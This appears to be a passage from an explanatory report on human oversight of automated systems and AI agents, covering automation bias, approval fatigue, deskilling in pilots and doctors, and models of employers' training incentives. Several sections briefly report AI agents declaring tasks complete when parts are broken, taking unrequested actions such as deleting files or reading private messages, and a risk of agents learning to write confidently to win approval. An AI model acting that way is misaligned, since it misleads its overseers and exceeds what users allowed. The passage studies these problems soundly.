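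Spot checks can still deter theft, since a customer doesn't know which items the employee will choose. They also give a reasonable estimate of the error rate across many trolleys if the choice is random. But a clean spot check is only weak evidence that a particular trolley has no errors. Similarly, an editor who looks up five of the 30 facts in an AI-written article will probably miss the error if only one is wrong.

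### Trusting the machine's silence

People tend to ignore an alarm once they learn that it is usually wrong. If they learn that it is usually right, they may stop looking for anything it doesn't flag. This is part of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated aid reports and miss what it leaves out. An attendant might let a customer leave with a full bag because the scale hasn't triggered an alert, or insist that a customer pay twice because the screen shows a payment due.

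In the 1990s, psychologists had students watch the instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that was nearly always right. When the aid failed to report a problem, these students were more likely to miss it than students who had only the instruments, even though both groups could see the same information.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this research to AI agents. They add that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Most review of AI output happens in this order, because the reviewer starts from the draft. They also cite studies in which people took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that a chatbot's answer was accurate. In this position paper, they argue for better-designed oversight and report no new experiment. Several other recent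 studies measure how people respond to agents.

### Approving what an agent asks to do

Coding agents usually ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most requests are harmless and a careful person would approve them too. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they do object when they have something substantial to consider.

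Anthropic, the AI company that makes the agent, then ran a direct test. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

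The decline resembles Mackworth's but is steeper, and it probably has more than one cause, since by then the testers had been working for longer and had seen dozens of harmless requests in a row. Tiredness is a weaker explanation for the low starting point. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result in support of replacing most requests with an automatic check, so it had a reason to welcome poor human performance. But even if people caught three times as many of these commands on their own computers, they would miss more than half.

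Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a gentler test with people from outside the software industry. Participants supervised an imaginary assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time.

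Some of those approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many people would appreciate. Excluding the phone call, the approval rate falls to 32%. The remaining approvals include 12 of 34 people letting the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, and two differences between the tests may explain why. More than a third of the requests in Yan's study were unwanted, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. Yan's participants also read a plain description of each action, with the recipient or the amount of money, whereas a developer often sees only the command itself. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py. The request looks routine,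 but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

That study analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files, and human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the permission request gave the user too little information (some cases involved both). The safeguard was therefore often off, but these numbers can't show how often approval fails, since every report describes something that went wrong. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests. Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

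### Careful people who approve without looking

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle such requests. How closely people looked depended on factors such as trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action.

Checking an agent's code and checking its actions seem to be separate habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* reports a survey of 203 developers. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Even a careful reading of the finished code won't reveal whether the agent opened a file of passwords along the way, and only 20% of the developers kept or audited a log of what their agents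 did.

Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and get more requests, but the gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems whose failure could hurt someone reported approving actions without close review more often than others did, for six of the seven types of action. The results are self-reported, and the survey can't explain the pattern. Still, it offers little support for the idea that warning workers about an AI system's risks will make them check its requests.

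Reviewing the code itself is also hard, because mistakes look like good work. About half of the developers (51%) found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 41% often had agents report a task as complete when parts were missing or broken. Readers can take a person's clumsy writing as a sign to look more closely, but an AI system may write its mistakes as smoothly as everything else. In an earlier experiment cited in the survey, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

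Good intentions don't necessarily change how people read. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but didn't review it more thoroughly overall. None of this research measures how many bugs professional reviewers let through in their daily work, the figure an employer would most want. To find out, someone would have to plant known faults in ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did with the X-rays.

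### When a person and an AI do worse together

Employers often assume that a person and an AI system will catch more errors together than either alone. Yan's study lets us check this in one small case. For a second group of 44 people, an AI model reviewed each of the assistant's actions first. It let eight go ahead and passed the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven unwanted actions and three necessary ones, which were false alarms.

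Participants then approved 46.1% of the seven. The table compares their results with those of people who decided on everything themselves, and with what would have happened if the model had blocked all ten actions. Yan didn't test that last arrangement, so its results are calculated.

| | Unwanted actions stopped (of 7) | Necessary actions carried out (of 11) | Right outcomes (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
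| Person decides on everything | 4.2 | 10.4 | 14.5 |
| Model passes on ten actions, person decides | 3.8 | 10.7 | 14.4 |
| Model blocks all ten actions | 7 | 8 | 15 |

The person and the model together did slightly worse than the model would have done alone, and about as well as a person without a model. People could tell necessary actions from unwanted ones to some extent, approving about 89% of the necessary actions that the model had passed to them and 46% of the unwanted ones. But they gained fewer than three necessary actions by overruling the model and let through more than three unwanted ones.

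The best arrangement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Someone who mainly wants the airport ride booked would rather have a person decide than have the model refuse three necessary tasks, but someone worried about their private messages should prefer the model. Counting right outcomes treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which they seldom are.

Rarity can't explain the second group's approvals. Seven of their ten requests were unwanted, compared with seven of 18 in the first group, so they should have found it easier to be suspicious. They may not have realised that a request meant the model had doubts. Or they may have assumed that a system clever enough to handle eight actions by itself would have stopped anything really bad, which would be automation bias. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

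A third group wrote rules in advance for what the assistant could do, and mostly chose to have it ask them each time. They approved 66.8% of its requests to take unwanted actions, a higher share than either of the other groups.

A person is most likely to improve on a good automatic check when they have information it lacks. A shopper prompted to rescan an item can look in the bag, which the machine can't do, and that may be why so many shoppers correct the error. Yan's participants judged the assistant's actions from much the same description the model had already used.

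## How people who monitor lose the skill to step in

A reviewer who knows the work well can judge it without relying on the machine's reports. But people mostly learn work by doing it, and an automated system does much of it for them. Their fallback skill, the ability to do or check the work when the system fails, may therefore fade while the system is working.

### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of this problem comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about the control rooms of industrial plants. Her argument has four steps:

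1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator has to watch the system and take over when it can't cope.
2. The routine work was also the operator's practice. Experienced operators bring a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while beginners keep overshooting. Someone who has only watched for a long time may become a beginner again.
3. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily remember what they often use.
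4. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong. They then need more skill than on an ordinary day, and they have less.

Suppose a plant has 200 disturbances a year and five operators, who each handle 40. If automation takes over the easiest 190, each operator gets two a year, both difficult. If better automation takes over 195, each gets one. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training. Frequent alarms keep operators in practice. Having operators call a more experienced colleague doesn't help much, since the colleague needs practice too.

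Bainbridge drew on earlier studies of operators, but she didn't measure how much skill people lost or how quickly. Later researchers have tried to measure both, mostly in pilots and doctors.

### Three different problems

A person may be unable to step in because they have lost a skill they once had. In that case, the worker has been deskilled rather than the job.

Someone who starts work after the automation arrives may never acquire the skill. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that their successors wouldn't have that experience. She doubted that classroom teaching could replace it, because people understand little of what they are taught about a process until they have used that knowledge.

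Even an expert whose skills are in practice may not know the current state of the system. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time, and neither does a developer who returns to an AI agent that has been changing files for an hour.

Giving people time to catch up can partly show whether they lost track of the situation or lack the skill to step in. An expert who does well after 20 minutes of reading had only lost track. Someone who still can't do the work has either lost the skill or never had it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) also distinguishes both problems from automation bias. Any of the three can lead someone to miss the same error, so the evidence is hard to interpret.

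### Airline pilots

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours, mostly in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

The 16 pilots mostly flew well by hand. While approaching the airport area without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to steer, they missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds and 5 of 48 altitudes. With the autopilot on, they missed four speeds and one altitude, and the differences were small enough to be chance. Only two of the pilots said they at least sometimes practised flying without these aids. The pilots did worse in the busy phase when they had to break off a landing and climb away. In one hand-flown condition, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds during this phase.

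The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. When they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the computer, only one of the 16 finished without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. Most could still operate the beacon equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to work out where they were and what came next, which the computer normally does.

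The researchers also secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 flew on until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

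Older research fits this pattern. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which pilots stopped flying for four months after training. The pilots kept most of their manual control skills but forgot much of what they had learned about procedures. Gan and Gan cite a wider review that found mental skills fade faster than physical ones.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for their pilots, so they couldn't measure how much skill any of them had lost. All 16 had trained with radio beacons and none practised with them any more, so forgetting is a likely explanation, but the navigation tasks may also have been harder than the steering. The second pilot was working with the researchers and carried out orders without offering advice, so a normal crew of two would probably have caught some of these errors.

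About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight whenever the computer navigates also stop practising navigation. If so, habitually losing track of the flight would gradually cause them to lose the skill. But there may be a simpler reason for the correlation, since people who daydream during a test make more mistakes in it.

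Pilots' skill at flying by hand may also fade more than this small study suggests. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a landing approach flown by hand with only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or time since flight school.

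An earlier experiment by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had over four times as many flying hours, but had made about three landings in the past month, compared with 17 for the first officers. Seven captains and two first officers went outside the limits for a pilot's licence. The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so the later study, which divided both short-haul and long-haul pilots by rank, is better evidence that practice matters.

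These results don't really contradict Casner's. He and his colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured average deviations, which also show small losses of precision. A pilot whose flying has become less precise can therefore still be acceptable by Casner's measure. Long flights, as well as automation, contribute to the loss of skill, because someone who flies for 12 hours at a time makes few landings whatever equipment the aircraft has.

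Pilots may not realise how rusty they are. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and they performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, Gillen's pilots also overrated their own skills. An employer that asks its staff whether they could manage without the software may therefore get a misleading answer.

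### Doctors looking for polyps

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that could become cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks. Doctors often judge the quality of colonoscopies by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. A computer switched the AI on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

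The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. The doctors may also have been more rushed, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Rates fell most at the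 centres where they had been highest at the start, as would happen if those high rates had been partly luck.

The results with AI also raise doubts about whether lost skill explains the whole fall on AI-free days. Earlier randomised trials suggested that AI should increase detection by about eight percentage points. But on days with AI, the Polish doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before they had any AI at all. Either the doctors' own searching had worsened by more than the software could make up for, or the patients or working conditions had changed. Such a change could also explain part of the fall on AI-free days.

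Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to help become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was on. A change in habits could happen quickly, but it would be surprising if doctors with an average of 27 years' experience forgot how to recognise an adenoma within three months. A change in habits might also be easy to reverse.

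Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed "skill reallocation" in a published letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They suggested that doctors might spend less effort scanning for polyps because the AI does it, and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. This is possible, but the study didn't measure any such benefit, and a patient examined on a day without AI still needs someone to scan for polyps. Three of the study's researchers, in a reply to this letter and other critics, described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for proper trials.

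A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted examinations that found a polyp at least 5 mm across, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory result.

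| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland: 19 experienced doctors, adenomas | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway: 6 experienced doctors, polyps of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway: 7 less experienced doctors, polyps of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed. The Polish estimate was a 31% fall. A loss that large looks unlikely in the Norwegian group, although the two studies counted different things. A smaller loss remains possible.

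Both results could be right. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians worked without it for a whole phase, long enough for old habits to return. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. But AI didn't help the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose much skill.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which doctors' detection without AI didn't decline after AI was introduced, although the doctors could have improved with experience over that time. A wider review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse at this task is weak, and the evidence for a permanent loss is even weaker.

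### Beginners

We have better reason to worry about people who are still learning. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) summarises an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers had to learn an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. Those who relied on AI gained little speed on average and ended up worse at reading and debugging code without help. They would need these same skills to check an AI agent's work.

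Singh and colleagues also describe a study by Bastani and others of high school students who had an AI tutor that didn't stop them from simply getting answers. The students solved more problems while they had the tutor, but when they lost it, they scored below classmates who had never used it.

Neither experiment shows that a skill faded, because the participants were only starting to learn it. We also can't tell from them whether people would catch up later in their careers. Gan and Gan point out that the effect on programmers depended on how they used the AI, so the damage isn't inevitable.

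Trainee doctors seem to have done better. The less experienced Norwegians found more polyps with AI and were no worse without it afterwards, once Pedersen and colleagues had adjusted for differences between patients. But each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the final phase. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better work than those who had trained without it. The comparison included only six doctors, so one or two talented people could account for the difference.

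One likely reason for the difference is how much of the task the AI takes over. A trainee doctor with a polyp detector still steers the camera, inspects the bowel and decides what each marked spot is. The marks may also serve as instant feedback. A programmer who asks an AI system for finished code can skip the work that teaches how the code works. If this is right, an employer should worry less about whether beginners use AI than about whether they still make the kinds of decisions they will later have to check.

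### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, people who depend on agents get less practice in weighing evidence and following a problem through, which are the skills they need to supervise the agents.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect. Much of it concerns people who use AI, not people who check it. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that doesn't show whether those people had become worse at finding mistakes in an essay. They also cite developers who say they struggle to stay engaged while supervising agents. Such accounts are good evidence that the work is tedious, but Gillen's pilots show why people's own accounts are a poor measure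 of their skill.

Overseeing an agent also differs from watching a control panel on which nothing happens, because reading an agent's code all day gives a developer some practice. Careful reading might preserve the ability to spot faults but not the ability to design a program from scratch. Skimming a summary and pressing "approve" probably preserves neither. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed reviewed code both ways, depending on what it was for, so two people with the same oversight role could keep very different amounts of skill.

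Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. This explains why agents are harder to supervise, but it doesn't rule out people getting better at it with experience.

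Mitchell and colleagues also describe how tired reviewers could make the agents themselves worse. AI developers often treat users' approval as a sign of success and train on it. If tired reviewers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training could push agents towards writing that way, which would make errors harder to notice. They present this as a risk and give no example of it happening.

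A direct test would measure how many planted faults reviewers find without AI, both before they start overseeing agents and some months later. It would need a comparison group who kept doing the work themselves. Gan and Gan, who propose a long-term study of this kind, say that existing research doesn't isolate the link between practising less and getting worse at finding faults unaided.

### How far this applies to checkouts

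Self-service checkouts provide little evidence about the loss of expert skill, because scanning isn't an expert skill. Customers can do it on their first visit without training. A cashier who returned to a staffed till after a year away might be slow for a few shifts and have to look up the codes for vegetables. The shop would have longer queues for a while, which is far less serious than a pilot stalling an aircraft.

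Attendants also get plenty of practice at stepping in. In ECR Retail Loss's survey, most dealt with age checks many times an hour, so their job is more like running Bainbridge's plant with frequent alarms than working in a modern cockpit. They may get less practice at spotting theft, which usually triggers no alert, but cashiers didn't necessarily have that skill to begin with.

Like pilots, checkout attendants do lose track of the situation they are monitoring. An attendant who answers an alert hasn't seen what the customer scanned, but can catch up in a few seconds. A developer may need an hour to reconstruct what an AI agent did, and a pilot may have less than a minute to work out what is happening.

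It therefore helps to ask how long an AI-assisted job takes to learn without AI, and how quickly someone would have to take over. The table gives rough judgements of both for typical versions of five jobs.

| Job | Time to learn the work without AI | If the AI fails | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting automatic transcripts | Days | Type the transcript, more slowly | Checkout |
| Answering simple questions that a chatbot couldn't | Weeks | Look up the answers | Checkout |
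| Reading medical scans with AI | Years | Find rare disease without a prompt | Colonoscopy |
| Reviewing an agent's code before release | Years | Find faults in unfamiliar code, usually with time to think | Colonoscopy |
| Supervising an agent that changes a live payment system | Years | Work out what is wrong while payments fail | Flying |

One job can belong in more than one row. The insurance clerks in the earlier example could go back to typing in claims within a day if their software failed, but judging disputed claims is more like medicine. If software had judged those claims for ten years, some of the original clerks might be rusty, and those hired since might never have judged one.

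## Why employers let fallback skill run down

The insurer could have kept its clerks in practice by having them judge some disputed claims without the software, but employers often have a financial reason not to do this. Practice reduces output every week and helps only when the system fails. If the worker has left by then, the benefit goes to another employer.

Suppose a clerk correctly settles 100 claims a week with the software and 60 without it. If the clerk works without it one day a week for practice, they settle eight fewer claims a week. They can then still settle 60 a week by hand when the software fails, while a clerk who never practised would manage only 30. If the software fails for one week in a working year of 50 weeks, the clerk who practises settles 30 more claims that week but 392 fewer over the other 49. The software would have to be down for more than ten weeks a year before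 practice increased the yearly total.

This calculation assumes that a claim missed during an outage costs the insurer no more than one missed in an ordinary week. If it cost more than 13 times as much, for example because of fines or lost customers, practice would be worthwhile even for a single week's outage. The value of practice therefore depends on how bad a failure would be, which an employer that has never had one can only guess.

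Employers may overlook some of these drawbacks when they decide whether to automate. In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) argue that companies usually compare processing time, error rates and the cost of each transaction, but leave out the loss of experienced staff's knowledge and of the ability to carry on by hand. The researchers, who work at the AI lab of the bank Santander, propose scoring each role for such risks from 0 to 1 and keeping a person in it if the score for lost knowledge reaches 0.70. They chose the weights by consensus within the lab. One of their examples, a senior role that needs a lot of expert judgement, scores only 0.56. They assume this risk grows by 0.03 a year, so the role would cross the threshold within five years, by which time the people with the knowledge might have left.

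### A better checker makes skill less valuable

Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff look for errors with an automated checker that is sometimes unavailable. The organisation chooses how much practice and training to pay for, aiming to minimise their cost plus the harm from missed errors. Its managers know that unused skill fades, so the result is not due to complacency.

The model measures people's ability to find errors with a standard statistic called d′:

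d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work wrongly flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. If the staff and the checker contribute independent evidence, their contributions to the square of d′ add up:

d′² = what untrained people can spot + trained skill + the checker's contribution

An organisation with an excellent checker has much less reason to pay to train people to a higher level, because the training costs the same as it would with a weak checker but improves detection far less. In the illustration, staff wrongly flag 5% of sound work. Untrained ability contributes 0.25, trained skill contributes between 0.48 and 5.12, and the checker contributes between 2.25 for the weakest and 16 for the strongest. By this formula, raising trained skill from 0.48 to 5.12 increases detection from 53% to 87% with the weakest checker, but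 only from 99.3% to 99.9% with the strongest.

The table gives the results after a long period in which the checker worked, followed by an interruption.

| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Strongest checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
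| After five periods without it | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| After ten periods without it | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

At first, the organisation with the strongest checker catches little more than the 12.6% that untrained people would catch. It starts rebuilding skill at once, and the gap shrinks from 53 percentage points to six after ten periods. Whether that is quick enough depends on what goes wrong in the meantime and on how long a period is, which the model does not set.

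This organisation hasn't made a mistake by its own standard. It misses 8.8% of errors on average across working periods and interruptions, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. It does worse only during interruptions, when it misses 41.3% instead of 23.0%. The checker in the illustration is unavailable about a fifth of the time. If interruptions were rarer, they would affect the average less, and the organisation would have even less reason to prepare for them.

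The result would change if the organisation had to be able to catch at least half of errors during any interruption. This minimum standard would raise its costs by about 15% with the strongest checker and not at all with the other two. Even then, it would spend less than half as much with the strongest checker as with the weakest. Those savings would easily cover a reserve of skill, but an organisation that only minimises its average costs won't pay for one.

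All three organisations in the table bear the full harm from their errors. An organisation that bears only part of it has another reason to let fallback skill decline. If it uses the middle checker and bears 30% of the harm, it catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%. Making employers pay for more of the harm would narrow that gap, but wouldn't by itself guarantee that they can cope with an interruption.

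During an interruption, staff can also compensate for lost skill by flagging more work. If they flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, detection in the organisation with the strongest checker rises from 21.5% to 50.6%. That might be sensible for a day or two, though it would hold up four times as much good work.

These figures come from a simulation and depend on the assumption that the checker and human skill are substitutes. Some tools make expertise more valuable because only an expert can interpret their results. An employer that buys such a tool could have good reason to train its staff more.

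### Training that starts too late

An employer might plan to retrain people once the system has failed. Gan and Gan show with a simple calculation why this may not be enough. Suppose the work requires a skill level of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and training that starts when the system fails first helps four periods later. Staff who begin at exactly 1 have fallen to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before the training takes effect. To stay at or above 1 for all four decisions, they must begin at

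1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

The organisation must therefore start with 37% more skill than the job requires. In the detection model above, staff who must always catch half of errors would have to start by catching about 60%. If they started at 50%, they would be catching only about 41% by the fourth decision.

The required reserve grows quickly with the delay. If new training took 12 periods to help instead of four, the starting level would have to be 1 ÷ 0.9¹¹, or about 3.2. A job that takes years to learn therefore needs a much larger reserve than one that takes weeks, unless people's skill fades very slowly.

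The loss rate and the delay are invented. An employer may need less than this if trainees who started earlier finish during the interruption, qualified people are available from elsewhere, or the system is repaired sooner. Doing the work by hand during that time might also stop people's skills from fading further. But an employer that relies on any of these should know how soon it would help.

### Which workers an employer keeps in practice

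Singh and colleagues ask which workers' skills a firm would choose to maintain. They cite Google's statement that AI now generates about three-quarters of its new code, which engineers then approve. If the AI fails, the firm needs engineers who can write the code themselves.

In their model, AI can improve in capability, which is how good its output is when it works, or in reliability, which is how often it works. All the workers in the model are less productive than a working AI, so giving them more of the task lowers output today. But they gain skill from being involved and lose it when the AI does everything.

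When there is only one employer, it gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, because they have the most to learn and their wages rise less as they improve. The firm stops providing practice once they are good enough to be a useful fallback, since more skill would mean higher wages for little return. If the firm expects AI to become more reliable, it provides less practice because it will need the fallback less often. Expected gains in the AI's capability make no difference, because the worker's skill matters to the firm only when the AI is not working at all.

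This last result seems to contradict Gan and Gan, who find that a better checker reduces investment in skill even if it fails just as often. The results differ because of what people do while the system is working. In Gan and Gan's model, staff help the checker find errors, so improving the checker leaves less for them to add. A reviewer who reads AI-written code every day is closer to that model, while a remote assistant who waits until a robotaxi needs help is closer to Singh and colleagues' model.

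Competition for workers can reverse who gets the practice. Singh and colleagues add a second firm to their model and assume that both firms pay the same market wage for a given level of skill. A firm can then attract people by offering jobs that teach them more. This works best for skilled workers, because a further gain in skill raises their future pay by more than it would raise a beginner's. The firm also gives up less by involving skilled workers, since their output is closer to the AI's. It may therefore give the most practice to its best workers and leave out the beginners, who probably need it most.

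In this version, more capable AI increases practice, because workers have more to learn and the job becomes more attractive. More reliable AI can increase or reduce practice. People in the model learn fastest from a system that usually works but sometimes fails, so a firm may offer the most practice when reliability is moderate. That result weakens or disappears if people learn only when the AI works or only when it fails.

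Mobility can also reduce practice overall. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that firms won't pay for training that is useful to any employer, because a trained worker can leave unless the firm raises the worker's pay to match. Singh and colleagues reach a similar result when workers care little about how much they would learn in a job. In one of their examples, only one of two identical firms trains its workers. Some trained workers later move, and the firm that did no training earns slightly more per worker, 7.732 against 7.465 in the model's units.

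In that example, the AI fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second, so it shows that such free-riding is possible, not that it is likely with today's systems. The model also covers only two periods, which leaves out most of a career, and assumes that the firm loses only output when there is a failure. A firm that feared a fatal accident would have a much stronger reason to keep people in practice.

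### How much practice would be enough

Even an employer that wants to preserve skill may find it expensive. In the model by Singh and colleagues, a worker's skill stays constant if the share of the work that goes through them is

h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

where π is how often the AI fails, γ is how quickly people lose skill when they are left out, and φ is how quickly they learn from handling failures. If γ and φ are equal, the share is 67% when the AI fails half the time, 91% when it fails a tenth of the time and 99% when it fails once in a hundred. *The Institutional Window* (2026) applies the formula to radiology and concludes that radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive help from the AI.

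The high figures depend on the assumption that people learn only when the AI fails. If that were right, preserving skill would cancel nearly all of the time saved by a reliable system. *The Institutional Window* also considers the case where checking a correct answer teaches half as much as handling a failure. The share for an AI that fails a tenth of the time then falls from 91% to about 65%, and it still rises as AI gets more reliable, but more slowly. Nobody seems to have measured how much a radiologist or programmer learns from checking correct work, so these percentages are a poor guide to how much practice to schedule.

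### Paying people to stay alert

Reviewers who can catch errors may still not look for them, since careful checking takes effort and rarely finds anything. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, business professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that employers have to pay more for vigilance as AI gets more reliable, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

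Suppose carefully checking a document takes the reviewer $1 worth of effort and catches every mistake. The employer can't see the effort, so it pays for each document that turns out to be correct. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, careful checking produces one more correct document in every ten. The reviewer therefore needs at least $10 per correct document to make the effort worthwhile. If the AI is wrong one time in 100, the payment must be at least $100, and at one in 1,000 it must be at least $1,000.

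An employer may then give up on a check that is worth doing. If one document in 1,000 has a mistake that costs $50,000, careful checking saves an average of $50 per document for $1 of effort. But the employer won't pay the reviewer $1,000 per document to check carefully. Wharton lists three ways a rational employer might respond: delay using the AI, rely on it without review, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

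Random spot checks don't solve the problem if pay still depends only on whether the work is correct, because the work is nearly always correct. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. If 5% of documents contain a planted mistake and the reviewer gets $20 for correcting each one, careful checking earns an average of $1 per document, however rarely the AI goes wrong. The reviewer must not be able to tell planted mistakes from real ones, or they could earn the $20 by looking only for the planted ones.

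The proof assumes that reviewers respond only to pay and effort, and that the employer can't fine them. Many reviewers also care about doing good work or fear being fired, so an employer may get some vigilance without paying $1,000 per document. The proof doesn't show how much, so that would have to be measured.

### Rules that require practice

A legal minimum amount of practice can counter some of these incentives. It applies to every employer, so a firm that trains its staff doesn't have to compete with one that saves money by skipping practice.

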